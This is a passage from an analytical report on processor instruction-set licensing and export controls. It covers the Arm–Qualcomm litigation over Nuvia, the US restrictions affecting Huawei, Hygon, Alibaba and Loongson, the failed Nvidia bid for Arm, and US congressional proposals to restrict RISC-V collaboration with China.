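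Qualcomm relied on testimony from Murali Annavaram, a computer engineering professor, that an instruction set is separate from a microarchitecture. That separation would put most of Nuvia's work beyond Arm's claims. The boundary is less clear in the decoder, the part of a processor that recognises each command, because Nuvia's chief executive had said Nuvia generated its decoder automatically. According to xpu.pub (2024), Annavaram had not clearly disproved Arm's case on this point.

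One of the jury's three questions was whether Qualcomm's own licence covered the disputed processors, and the jury found for Qualcomm. Noreika later reviewed the evidence and let the finding stand. Nuvia had no finished product when Qualcomm bought it, and Qualcomm cancelled Nuvia's server chip. Work on the four disputed designs began after the purchase, between July 2021 and February 2023. Arm's own messages also hurt its case. Soon after Qualcomm announced the deal, Arm employees wrote that Qualcomm had a "reasonably bombproof" architecture licence. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, complained that Nuvia's licence had left a route to "blow a hole" in Arm's revenue plan.

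On the second question, the jury found that Arm had not proved that Qualcomm breached Nuvia's licence. A company can only breach a contract it has signed or taken over, and Qualcomm had expressly refused to take this one over. The jury could not agree on the third question, whether Nuvia had breached the licence.

In September 2025 Noreika decided that last question in Nuvia's favour as well. Under California law, which governed the contract, Arm had to show that the alleged breach had harmed it. Arm had refused to disclose its contracts with other customers, so it had no evidence that the dispute had damaged its licensing business. Haas had testified that Arm's revenue reached record levels after it terminated Nuvia's licence. Noreika did not let Arm argue that it had lost royalties, because it hadn't disclosed this claim in time.

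The judgment is a narrower precedent than Qualcomm (2025) implied by calling it a complete victory and a confirmation of its right to innovate. Noreika never decided whether Nuvia had breached its duty to return or destroy technology, or whether that duty could cover a processor the licensee had designed. Qualcomm won mainly because it already had a broad licence of its own. A buyer without one would have had to accept Arm's price, and an independent Nuvia would have had no second licence to fall back on. Arm said it would appeal, according to The Star's *Arm plans to appeal final ruling in Qualcomm dispute* (2025), and filed notice the next day.

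### The threat to terminate and the withheld tests

In October 2024, eight weeks before the trial, Arm had also threatened Qualcomm's own licence. Its notice listed three alleged breaches: Qualcomm was marketing products based on Nuvia's work, was asking Arm to support and verify more of them, and had sued Arm. If Qualcomm did not correct these within 60 days, Arm would claim the right to end the licence.

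Arm's termination notice was a much larger threat than the first suit, because it put at risk every processor that Qualcomm designed under the licence. The 60-day notice period ended on 21 December, one day after the jury's verdict. On 8 January Arm withdrew the notice and said it had no current plan to terminate the licence, but it reserved its rights while the litigation continued.

In its own suit, filed in April 2024, Qualcomm accused Arm of failing to deliver technical material that the licence required. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2* identifies the material as software patches and the Arm Compliance Kit, which is used to verify processors.

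An owner can delay a licensee's product while the licence remains formally in force by withholding patches to the compliance kit, which contains test programs with known correct results. Engineers run these programs on a simulation of the new core to check that it executes every command exactly as the manual requires, including in rare cases such as two cores writing to the same place in memory. If a test fails, either the core or the test may be wrong, and a patch from the owner can settle which. Without the patch, the licensee may spend weeks looking for a fault that doesn't exist, or miss a real one until after tape-out, when it is expensive to correct. Customers who hear that verification is late may order elsewhere.

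Qualcomm argued that this had happened. It said it needed the material to test its processors and that Arm's conduct had complicated negotiations with customers, including Meta, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2*. Qualcomm managers had testified in 2024 that Arm tried to turn customers against Qualcomm, heise reported in *ARM loses across the board to Qualcomm*. Arm disputed Qualcomm's account and said Qualcomm had not proved significant financial harm.

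On 13 October 2026 the jury found that Arm had breached the architecture licence and had intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's business relationship with Meta. It awarded Qualcomm $1 on each of these claims, though Dunya News' *Qualcomm, Arm head to court again in high-stakes contract dispute* (2026) had mentioned potential damages in the billions before the trial. The jury rejected Qualcomm's other four claims, and both companies declared victory.

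The verdict establishes that an owner can breach an architecture licence by how it treats a licensee, even without terminating the licence. But $2 in damages will not deter anyone. Nominal damages usually mean that the jury accepted the wrong but not the claimed loss, and this kind of loss is hard to prove. Qualcomm would have had to show which orders it would have won if the tests had arrived on time.

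The larger decision is whether Qualcomm may suspend its royalty payments to Arm for up to five years, as it has requested. Judge Noreika had yet to rule on this in late October, according to Design & Reuse's *Qualcomm Wins Key Claims Against Arm, but Damages Total Just $2*. Reports from the 2024 trial put Qualcomm's payments to Arm at about $300 million a year, so a five-year suspension of all of them would be worth about $1.5 billion. The suspension may cover less, since Qualcomm also pays for finished cores under its separate technology licence. Arm could also appeal against any order allowing a suspension.

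### Arm as a competitor of its customers

For most of its history Arm licensed its technology to nearly every company in the industry and sold no chips itself, so licensees could show Arm their plans without helping a rival. Regulators tried to protect this neutrality when Nvidia sought to buy Arm. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block the deal in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm's technology to hold back its competitors. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

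At the 2024 trial, Haas played down any ambition to make chips. But evidence in the case showed that Arm's managers had discussed both making chips and raising royalties by up to 300 percent. In March 2026, Arm presented its own server processor, the AGI CPU, with Meta as its lead customer and development partner.

Arm now competes with some of its licensees for orders from data-centre operators. When licensees ask for help with compliance tests, Arm also learns what they are building and what doesn't work yet. Qualcomm accused Arm of trying to put its own products ahead of those of its long-standing partners. The October verdict gives this accusation some support, because it found that Arm intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's dealings with Meta, which is Arm's lead customer. The verdict does not establish that Arm did so in order to sell Meta its own processor.

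Arm also has a strong reason for restraint. Royalties and licence fees are still the core of its business, and a licensee that fears unfair treatment can look for another instruction set. Qualcomm bought Akeana, a start-up that designs RISC-V processors, in the same month as the verdict. This reason for restraint will weaken if Arm's own chips come to earn more than its licences. Arm's move into selling chips is unwelcome in any case for a government that hopes to use Arm as a chokepoint, because it gives every large licensee a commercial reason to prepare to leave, whether or not the licensee fears export controls.

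### What is left of the power to cut someone off

An owner's legal position is strongest against a company that has no licence yet. US antitrust law seldom forces a company to deal with a rival, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Intel and AMD can therefore keep almost everyone else out of x86, even though anyone can read the manuals. One exception, from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), concerned a company that ended a profitable cooperation with a competitor, so an established licensee has a somewhat better case than a newcomer.

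Regulators can go further than courts when the owner has broken competition rules in other ways. In 2010 the FTC settled an antitrust case against Intel by requiring it to offer Via, a small Taiwanese maker of x86 processors, a five-year extension of its licence. Intel also had to change its agreements with AMD, Nvidia and Via so that these companies could consider mergers and joint ventures with less risk of a patent suit. The order weakened the change-of-ownership clause in AMD's agreement, but did not create a general right to an x86 licence.

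Terminating the licence of a company with money and a broad contract is slow and uncertain. Arm sued Qualcomm over Nuvia's designs in August 2022, and more than four years later Qualcomm is still selling processors based on Oryon cores. A licensee under threat can keep using its stock of designs during the lawsuit unless a judge orders it to stop early. A cross-licence adds the risk of retaliation, which probably restrained Intel in 2009 more than any court did. Arm faces less of this risk with most of its customers because they do not own essential parts of its instruction set.

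An owner can still put pressure on a licensee without terminating its licence. It can refuse to renew, charge more for the next version, redesign a product so that the old licence no longer covers the products that work with it, or respond slowly to requests for tests. These methods worked for Intel against Nvidia and, for a few years, against AMD. They take effect gradually and mainly hurt future products. Small licensees are more vulnerable to them than these cases suggest, because AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm could all afford years of litigation, while a start-up may run out of money before its first hearing.

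These limits apply when an owner acts on its own initiative. A licensee can bring a claim against Arm or Intel under its contract, but it has no right to a delivery that the law forbids. If a government prohibits the owner from supplying a particular company, the courts that protected Qualcomm could do little to enforce that company's contract.

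## What happened when governments restricted processor licences?

On 16 May 2019 Arm told its staff to stop working with Huawei, one of its largest Chinese customers, because the US government had just put Huawei on the Entity List and Arm believed that US export law now applied to its own designs. Over the next few years, export controls also cut off AMD's Chinese partner Hygon and kept Arm's fastest cores from Alibaba. All three customers kept a supply of processors, mainly because of what they already held or could still buy.

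### Huawei and Arm

Arm told employees in an internal memo to halt existing contracts, technical support and talks about new business with Huawei, the BBC reported in *Huawei*. Employees could not deliver code or updates, or discuss technical matters, according to Design & Reuse's *Arm Deals Massive Blow to Huawei*.

Arm is a Japanese-owned British company, but US export controls can cover a foreign company's product if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of the product's value. For China, that share is usually 25 percent. Arm has design teams in Texas and California, and it said in its memo that its designs contained "US origin technology".

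According to Counterpoint Research's *ARM Officially Announces It Will Continue to Supply Huawei and HiSilicon* (2019), Huawei already had a perpetual architecture licence for version 8 of Arm's instruction set. It had used this licence in January 2019 for the Kunpeng 920, a server processor with up to 64 cores of Huawei's own design. Its phone processors used finished cores from Arm, so a long suspension would have hurt Huawei's phones more than its servers. One analyst told the BBC that the blow to Huawei's business could be "insurmountable".

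The suspension lasted about nineteen weeks. On 25 September Arm confirmed that it would keep supplying Huawei, according to TechNode's *Arm restores ties with Huawei claiming its technology UK originated* (2019). Euronews' *Arm to continue supplying chip technology to Huawei* (2019) reports that a month later an Arm spokeswoman said versions 8 and 9 of its architecture were of UK origin. When Arm launched version 9 in 2021, it told the South China Morning Post that Huawei could license that version too, and that it had informed the US government of its legal review. Arm did not say whether Huawei had done so.

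Arm began and ended the suspension based on its own reading of American law. Its statement about UK origin covered versions of the architecture, but a finished core that Arm designed in Texas might have a different origin.

Huawei's products from this period show no clear damage. The Kirin 990 phone chip, released in September 2019, used Arm's Cortex-A76 core rather than the newer A77, but Arm had introduced the A77 only that May, probably too late for this chip. Huawei used the A77 in the Kirin 9000 a year later. The long interruption came after that, when Huawei lost access to foreign foundries. The phone chip that SMIC made for Huawei in 2023 had large cores that Huawei designed itself, still compatible with Arm's instruction set. In 2025 Huawei announced a Kunpeng server processor with up to 192 cores.

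### AMD and Hygon

AMD had less room for interpretation because it is an American company and was licensing American technology. In 2016 it agreed to share its x86 server design with a Chinese investment company, Tianjin Haiguang, known as THATIC or Higon. AMD expected $293 million in licence fees, plus royalties.

The partners set up two companies. AMD owned 51 percent of Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC) and 30 percent of Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design (Hygon), according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*. HMC held the technology that AMD licensed to the venture, and Hygon designed and sold chips based on it. The partners probably chose this structure because of AMD's cross-licence with Intel. AMD's majority stake made HMC its subsidiary, which gave HMC a better claim to the rights in that agreement than a Chinese-controlled company would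 have had.

Hygon's first product, Dhyana, closely resembled AMD's EPYC server processor, with Chinese encryption functions added. It used Zen, the core design AMD had introduced in 2017. Dhyana was a working chip by the time the US government acted, and Wccftech's *AMD THATIC Hit With U.S. Blacklist, No More Zen Cores For China* reports that it had appeared at a trade show in the United States.

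In June 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put both joint ventures, Higon, and the supercomputer maker Sugon on the Entity List. According to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), Sugon was one of three organisations leading China's development of exascale supercomputers, machines capable of a billion billion calculations a second, and had publicly acknowledged having military customers. It also owned most of Higon, which owned most of Hygon. Any delivery to the listed companies that was subject to US export controls now needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default.

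AMD lost little from the listing. An analyst quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2019) called the venture a high-margin business but "not material" to AMD. Shortly before the listing, AMD had said that it had licensed only one generation of its technology and planned no further transfers, so we can't tell how much technology the listing itself withheld. It did stop AMD from providing technical help or later deciding to license newer designs.

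Hygon kept developing processors from the design it already had. Its revenue rose from about 0.4 billion yuan in 2019 to 9.2 billion in 2024, helped by state customers who prefer Chinese suppliers. It also sells AI accelerators. By 2025 its largest server processor had 64 cores, a number AMD had reached in 2019. Six years is only a rough measure of the gap, because core counts don't show how fast each core is. Restrictions on Chinese foundries also affected Hygon.

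### How a threshold catches a core

Alibaba was not on the Entity List when it tried to buy Arm's fastest server core, the Neoverse V series. Arm did not sell it the core because it had concluded that the US and British governments would refuse export licences, according to a Financial Times report carried by Rappler in December 2022. As far as the newspaper knew, Arm had never before decided that it could not export its most advanced designs to China. *US, UK export controls hit China's access to Arm's chip designs*, published by The Standard, connects the controls to technologies listed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China, agree on common lists of dual-use goods and each apply them through their own law. The UK origin of Arm's technology had helped Huawei in 2019 but did not help Alibaba, because British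 law also restricted the core.

Setting a threshold is harder for a core than for a finished chip. A chip's speed depends on how many cores it contains and how fast its clock runs, and the buyer of a core decides both later. A rule for core designs therefore has to be based on how much one core does per clock cycle.

The Wassenaar list contains such a measure. It covers technology for developing a processor core that can produce more than a certain number of 64-bit floating-point results per clock cycle, a limit that stood at four for many years. (Floating-point numbers have a movable decimal point, and 64 bits is the usual precision for scientific simulation.) Arm does not say which entry it applied, but this one fits its products:

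| Arm core | Vector units | 64-bit results per unit and cycle | Results per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoverse N2 | 2 units, 128 bits wide | 2 | 4 |
| Neoverse V1 | 2 units, 256 bits wide | 4 | 8 |
| Neoverse V2 | 4 units, 128 bits wide | 2 | 8 |

In the table, a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one result. By this count, the N2 is exactly at the limit and both V cores are at twice the limit. Alibaba had already presented a server processor with 128 N2 cores, the Yitian 710, in 2021.

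A buyer can get around this kind of limit by using more cores. A chip with 64 V2 cores can produce 512 results per cycle (64 × 8), and so can a chip with 128 N2 cores (128 × 4). The N2 chip needs more silicon to reach the same peak, and it runs programs slowly if they can't be divided among many cores. But cloud companies mostly run many small jobs at once, so they lose less than one might expect from the threshold. A company with an architecture licence and a strong design team can also build its own wide core, as Huawei could, without receiving a restricted design from Arm.

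Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that Arm met some Chinese demand by licensing cores below the thresholds. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) describes the same practice and adds that the restrictions have had no material effect on its business so far.

The rules have since become stricter for designs, but they leave a large opening for finished chips. Britain aligned its controls on high-performance cores with American ones in 2025, according to Flaherty's *Farewell Cortex as ARM looks to product rebranding and China risks*. Arm cannot license the current Neoverse V3 to Chinese chip designers, as Tom's Hardware's *Arm to sell its new AGI CPU in China* explains, but it can sell them the AGI CPU, a finished processor with 136 V3 cores, because the chip's performance is within the limits for finished products. In June 2026 Arm announced the Chinese internet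 company ByteDance as a customer, according to The Standard's *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip*. By September the computer maker Lenovo had also become a customer, as Caixin's *Arm Lands Lenovo, ByteDance Unit as First China Customers for AGI Chip* (2026) reports.

Restricting design licences while allowing chip sales makes sense if the aim is to keep design knowledge out of China. A chip buyer doesn't receive the design files and needs new chips for every server, and a government can stop those deliveries. A design licensee could keep making chips from the files for years if it had a foundry. But this policy does little to limit computing power. ByteDance can buy the restricted cores by the million if Arm and TSMC can make enough of them. The Next Web's *ByteDance and Oracle are using Arm's in-house AGI CPU* (2026) reports that ByteDance is also designing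 its own CPUs.

A ban on finished CPUs would be hard to draw up. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, said in June 2026 that the US government "would have to limit everything", according to The Standard. Haas wants to sell these chips, but he has a point, because the CPUs in AI data centres are closely related to those in ordinary servers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, focuses on AI chips, overseas data centres and the companies that manufacture or package advanced chips. Its summary mentions no new limit on CPU cores.

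### Arm's trouble with its own Chinese company

Arm's control over its technology in China also depends on Arm China, a company it does not control. In 2018 Arm sold 51 percent of this business to investors led by the private equity firm HOPU for $775 million. Arm China became the exclusive distributor of Arm's designs in the country.

In June 2020 the board of Arm China voted to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest. Wu refused to go. He was the company's registered legal representative and held its official seal, which a Chinese company needs to sign contracts and change its registration. The Wire China describes the boardroom conflict and the accompanying lawsuits in Chinese courts. The authorities in Shenzhen did not register new managers until April 2022.

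The month before, Arm had moved its stake in Arm China to a company owned by its Japanese parent, SoftBank. HOPU and other Chinese parties hold the remaining 52 percent, according to Flaherty. Arm China was still Arm's largest customer, with 17 percent of its revenue in the year to March 2025. When Arm sold shares to the public in 2023, it warned investors about this relationship, and an analyst quoted by the South China Morning Post spoke of "incomplete control or lack of oversight".

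This case bears on any plan to restrict licences, although no government restricted one here. Arm can refuse to send new designs from Britain, but it cannot easily make Arm China stop helping a customer with designs already in the country. Arm also depends on Arm China for much of its information about what Chinese licensees sell, so a government that wanted Arm to monitor their use of its designs would be relying on Arm China too.

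### Loongson gives up MIPS

Loongson, a processor company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has gone further than the others by replacing its instruction set. It began in 2001 with chips that ran software written for MIPS. Like the American company Lexra, it first left out the four instructions that MIPS Technologies had patented. It later took a MIPS licence and designed its own cores under it.

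MIPS then changed hands several times. The American start-up Wave Computing, which owned it from 2018, gave a Shanghai company, CIP United, the exclusive right to license MIPS in China, and went bankrupt in 2020. Loongson and CIP United disputed the extent of Loongson's rights. In 2021 Loongson introduced its own instruction set, LoongArch. CIP United maintained that LoongArch derived from MIPS, and programmers who reviewed Loongson's contributions to Linux also noticed strong similarities. Loongson later announced that arbitrators in Hong Kong had decided the dispute in its favour.

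The company that put pressure on Loongson over its licence was therefore Chinese. The US government added Loongson to the Entity List only in March 2023, by which time Loongson no longer needed a foreign instruction set.

The new hardware came quickly. Loongson had presented its last main desktop processor for MIPS at the end of 2019, and its first LoongArch processor followed in mid-2021, a normal interval between generations. Loongson could reuse much of its circuitry, since only the parts that recognise and carry out commands depend closely on the instruction set. Software took more work. Programmers had to adapt Linux, compilers and other basic programs, and support for LoongArch was added to the main version of Linux in 2022. For programs that nobody has adapted, Loongson offers software that translates x86, Arm or MIPS commands as the program runs, which makes the program somewhat slower.

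LoongArch processors have sold mainly to government offices, schools and state companies, which can standardise on a limited set of programs. Loongson's best desktop processor of 2023 was roughly as fast as an inexpensive Intel chip from 2020. Loongson's example shows that a company can replace an instruction set in a few years if it already designs its own cores and its customers will wait for the software. A phone maker with millions of foreign customers would find this much harder.

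### Regulators and the Nvidia bid

While export officials were limiting whom Arm could supply, competition authorities were trying to keep Arm supplying everyone else. Nvidia offered $40 billion for Arm in September 2020. It promised to keep licensing Arm's designs to its competitors and to protect the confidential information they gave Arm.

The British competition authority did not think such promises were enough. In its 2021 report it said that Nvidia could harm rivals by restricting access to Arm's designs or making them work less well with rivals' products. It expected this to reduce competition in data centres, cars, connected devices and games consoles. An owner can delay deliveries and choose which features to develop first, and an outside monitor would struggle to prove that either was deliberate. The later dispute between Qualcomm and Arm over compliance tests showed how hard this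 is. The British government also ordered a review on national security grounds, the European Commission opened an investigation, and the FTC sued. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022.

Chinese companies had also objected, fearing that an American owner would make Arm easier for Washington to control. Nvidia's ownership alone would not have brought all of Arm's technology under US export controls. But Nvidia could have moved design work to the United States, which would have made later cores US-origin.

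The authorities treated equal access to Arm as a public interest because hundreds of companies had built products on it. Ten months after the deal failed, the Financial Times reported that American and British controls were keeping the best Neoverse cores from Chinese companies. The two policies are legally compatible, since competition authorities protect rivals from a dominant owner and export controls serve national security. But they conflict commercially, because each exception governments make to Arm's neutrality gives its customers more reason to prepare an alternative.

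### How much time the restrictions cost

The simple model of delay, replacement time minus the useful life of existing stock, helps to explain why these restrictions had such modest effects.

| Company | What it could no longer get | What it already held | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | New cores and support from Arm, for nineteen weeks | Perpetual version 8 licence, own server cores | None in its next phone chips |
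| Hygon | AMD's help and later designs | One complete generation of AMD's design | Sales grew, technology fell behind AMD's |
| Alibaba | Neoverse V cores | A 128-core chip with N2 cores | Weaker cores, no loss of supply |

A perpetual licence is an unusual kind of stockpile because making chips doesn't use it up. It loses value only as software starts to need instructions from later versions of the architecture. Huawei could have kept designing server processors based on version 8 of Arm's architecture for many years, even if Arm had never resumed deliveries.

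If the suspension had lasted, Huawei would have had to replace the finished Arm cores in its phones. It had replaced the large cores by 2023, four years after the suspension. This is only a rough guide to how long replacement takes, because Huawei had Arm's cooperation for most of that time and may have felt little urgency, while the loss of its foundries slowed its work. Still, Huawei might have missed several generations of phone chips if the 2019 suspension had been permanent. The restriction had so little effect partly because it was so short.

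Hygon's case is better evidence of a lasting delay, because the restriction has been in force for more than seven years. AMD has introduced several new core designs in that time, while Hygon has had to make its own improvements. But many of Hygon's customers care more about a secure supply than about speed, so they can accept an older processor.

All three companies also had large engineering teams and plenty of money. A start-up with no licence, no finished design and no foundry contract might have had to give up its product. Such a company would attract little attention, so the known cases probably make processor restrictions look weaker than they are.

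### Do these processors matter for training AI?

Export officials did not write most of these restrictions with AI training in mind. BIS justified listing Hygon by citing supercomputers and their military uses. The Wassenaar measure for cores counts 64-bit results, which matter for simulating weapons or the weather, while AI developers train most models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

Even a restricted core can do little of the arithmetic needed for training. Suppose each of the AGI CPU's 136 cores has four 128-bit vector units and runs at the chip's top speed of 3.7 billion cycles a second. In each cycle, a unit can do a multiplication and an addition on each of four 32-bit numbers, so a core can perform 32 operations per cycle and the whole chip about 16 trillion a second (136 × 32 × 3.7 billion). Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform almost 1,000 trillion a second at 16-bit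 precision. The lower precision favours the H100 somewhat, but a developer would still not choose such CPUs to train a large model.

Huawei's Ascend 910 accelerator contains Arm-compatible cores for control tasks, and it is sometimes described as an Arm chip, including in the Euronews report. Its matrix arithmetic runs on Huawei's own Da Vinci cores, which have a separate instruction set that Arm doesn't own. Permanently losing Arm's technology would have forced Huawei to change the control processors, but not the Da Vinci cores that do the training.

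CPUs matter more as hosts for accelerators and for running AI agents. When it launched its chip, Arm (2026) said that growing network traffic from agents was also raising demand for CPUs. In July, Arm (2026) told shareholders that, according to the market research firm IDC, spending on Arm-based servers with accelerators had overtaken spending on x86 servers with accelerators.

A Chinese developer with enough accelerators would still need many good CPUs. It can choose among Huawei's Kunpeng, Hygon's x86 processors, Arm's finished chip and, unless it is individually sanctioned, processors from Intel and AMD. To create a shortage, the US government would have to restrict all the foreign processors and limit how many chips Chinese foundries can make for Huawei and Hygon.

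## Can an open instruction set be restricted?

A government that wants to restrict Arm or x86 designs can give orders to their owners, but RISC-V has no such owner. Anyone can download the specification and build a processor from it without signing a contract, so there is no licence to withdraw. Since 2023 several members of the US Congress have nevertheless asked the Commerce Department to stop China from benefiting from American work on RISC-V. The department's options depend on how much of a RISC-V processor is public.

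### What is open and what is not

Himelstein, then chief technology officer of RISC-V International, compares the instruction set to Wi-Fi and Bluetooth in *RISC-V* (2023). The Wi-Fi standard specifies which signals a router must send, but not how to build a good radio. Similarly, the RISC-V specification defines the commands but not the microarchitecture. The smallest version has 40 commands, such as those for adding, comparing and moving data to and from memory. Multiplication, floating-point arithmetic and vector arithmetic are optional extensions. The specification also reserves some bit patterns for commands that designers invent and need not publish.

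Designers have to work out for themselves how many commands a chip should handle at once, how it should guess which way a program will branch, and how it should keep the right data close at hand. They then have to verify the design, which was a significant barrier to entry between 2015 and 2019, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026), and companies began to license cores that a supplier had already checked. SiFive, a Californian company founded by the inventors of RISC-V to make custom chips, switched to selling cores.

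Most fast RISC-V cores are commercial products with confidential design files and a licence fee, much like Arm's. The main exception is XiangShan, whose design files are published by a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Most of the basic software is public too, but someone has to adapt and tune it. In 2023 Google, Intel, NVIDIA, Qualcomm, Samsung and others set up a project called RISE to do this. It has paid outside contractors close to €2 million, and its members also contribute their own engineers' time. A Chinese chip company can use the resulting compilers and Linux improvements on the same terms as an American one. Loongson had to arrange much of this work itself for its LoongArch instruction set.

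### From Berkeley to Switzerland

RISC-V began in 2010 at the University of California, Berkeley, where Krste Asanović and his students Andrew Waterman and Yunsup Lee wanted an instruction set for their own research and teaching. The existing ones were proprietary or outdated. The team published its first manual in May 2011. According to *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground*, a Reuters report in The Standard, RISC-V later benefited from funding by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Other universities showed little interest at first, because they wanted to teach what industry used. The team expected a small academic crowd at its first workshop in January 2015, but 40 companies came.

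A foundation took over the standard that year and moved to Switzerland in 2020 as RISC-V International. It describes the move as a way to stay independent of any one company or country. According to CSIS, the organisation wanted to avoid possible breaches of US sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese members.

Members write new extensions together. A task group of their engineers drafts the text, and an architecture committee comments on it. The group then freezes the draft and invites public comments. Finally, the Technical Steering Committee ratifies each specification, and the board of directors also approves the most important ones. In August 2026, for instance, the board approved a standard for protecting areas of memory. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University had led its development.

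A ratified RISC-V extension does not change, and later improvements come as new extensions. The manual carries a Creative Commons licence that the publisher cannot revoke. If RISC-V International closed, companies could keep using everything it has ratified. An Arm licensee, by contrast, may need a new contract for the next version of the architecture.

Chinese and American organisations are the two largest groups of members. 快科技's *开源芯片挡不住！中美RISC-V合作反而加深* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the public membership list, counts 89 Chinese and 87 American organisations. Together they make up 42 percent of the total, so there are about 420 organisations, from 37 countries. Half of the members in the highest tier are Chinese and 38 percent are American. CSIS's larger figure of more than 4,000 members in 70 countries includes individuals.

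### Why export rules stop at published technology

US export rules cover information as well as goods. BIS can require a licence before an American company sends a chip's design files to China, or explains them to a Chinese engineer. But the rules exclude published information, meaning information the public can obtain and share without restriction.

This exclusion exists partly because officials cannot keep a downloadable document out of one country, and partly because restricting publication could violate the constitutional right to free speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that licensing the export of encryption source code violated that right. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. A ban on publishing instruction sets would probably lead to a similar lawsuit.

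The exclusion does not cover everything people make with the published information. An AI chip with RISC-V cores faces the same performance limits as any other AI chip. An unpublished SiFive core is controlled technology if it is fast enough, just like Arm's Neoverse V cores. The Wassenaar measure, which counts 64-bit results per clock cycle, does not depend on the instruction set.

Standards work is harder to classify, because engineers exchange drafts and arguments before anything is public. When the US government put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American companies withdrew from important telecommunications standards bodies. According to CSET, BIS responded with an exemption for standards work and later widened it. BIS issued another rule on standards work in July 2024.

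### The letters to the Commerce Department

Reuters reported in October 2023 that lawmakers from both parties wanted the Biden administration to act on RISC-V. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before dealing with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, said he feared that export law was "not equipped" for open-source technology.

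In November 2023, eighteen members of both houses of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Commerce about RISC-V (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). They argued that Western companies dominate the intellectual property for chip design and that governments can require licences for it, but that RISC-V gives Chinese companies a way around those licences. They noted that Chinese membership of RISC-V International had grown sharply since 2018, when the United States began to tighten its controls. They also cited a Chinese academic who linked RISC-V to "technological self-reliance", and a report that Biren, a Chinese AI chip company on the Entity List, was working with RISC-V.

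The lawmakers wanted to stop American engineers from passing on their expertise without government approval. They did not ask for a ban on the specification. With a licence requirement, the government would also learn which American companies were working with which Chinese ones.

Critics accused the lawmakers of not understanding open standards. Mitchell offers a more charitable reading in *Understanding “RISC-y Business”*, a lawyer's blog post. Openness makes everyone's technology advance faster, but it also narrows the leader's advantage. A government that expects a military conflict may accept slower progress to keep a larger lead. Mitchell doesn't endorse the proposals. A restriction preserves a lead only if it slows the other side more than the country imposing it.

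In April 2024 the Commerce Department replied that it was reviewing the risks and whether it had suitable powers to address them, according to *Tech war*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. It added that it would have to act carefully to avoid harming American companies in international groups that work on RISC-V.

On 30 September 2025, Warner (2025) wrote to the head of BIS with a narrower proposal. He acknowledged that BIS had historically not applied its rules to most open-source technology, and his office said he wanted to keep that policy. He was concerned about organisations run by their corporate members. According to Warner, Chinese companies held nearly half the seats on RISC-V International's board, including Huawei and the processor maker Phytium, both on the Entity List. He asked BIS to consider using its authority over "deemed exports" when American companies contribute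 to projects that such companies help to govern. A deemed export is a release of controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States.

There is no sign that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on either letter. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved several export control bills, but Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) attributes them to concerns about access to technology such as NVIDIA's chips. The summary of BIS's November 2026 rule contains no controls on instruction sets or standards work. The rule's foundry provisions may still affect Chinese RISC-V companies, since the provisions leave chip designers in China fewer ways to show that an advanced chip does not need a licence.

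### What each measure could stop

The proposals differ in which part of RISC-V they would reach.

| Measure | What it could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing the specification | New publications from the United States | Use of every ratified version, publication from Switzerland |
| Licences for Americans who work with Chinese organisations on RISC-V | Joint drafting, consulting and technical support | Chinese standards work and chip design |
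| Deemed-export limits where Entity List companies help to govern | Unpublished American contributions | Use of the published results, including by those companies |
| Licences for fast commercial cores | Sales of American cores to Chinese designers | Use of Chinese cores such as XuanTie and XiangShan |
| Limits on American software contributions | Future tuning by American engineers | Use of all code that is already public |

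A ban on publication would be the least effective restriction. TechHQ's *Here’s why restricting China from RISC-V tech would hurt the US* quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia who points out that anyone can find the instruction set online.

Requiring licenses for Americans to participate in RISC-V is legally more plausible. Kevin Wolf, an export control lawyer who once served in the Commerce Department, told Reuters that regulating open discussion of technology is less common than regulating physical products, but not impossible. He thought existing chip export rules could provide a legal framework. CSET considers controls on US persons' activities the only clear option for BIS, because RISC-V International is outside the United States.

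Opponents dispute how much such a rule would withhold. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that often defends technology companies' interests, argued in July 2024 that some officials misunderstand standards meetings. Export Compliance Daily's *Don’t Restrict US Participation in RISC-V Chip Standards Talks, ITIF Says* reports ITIF's view that participants discuss what a chip must do and do not hand over confidential technology. CSIS likewise argues that companies put their sensitive designs into their own processors and have no duty to share them with other members.

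This reply is convincing for the specification itself. A memory protection standard, for example, specifies which checks to make but not how to make them quickly. The reply is less convincing for Gallagher's broader proposal, which would cover any dealings on RISC-V technology. An American company that helps a Chinese customer fit a fast core into a server chip passes on valuable experience. But BIS could control such help directly, under the rules for unpublished technology, without interfering in standards work.

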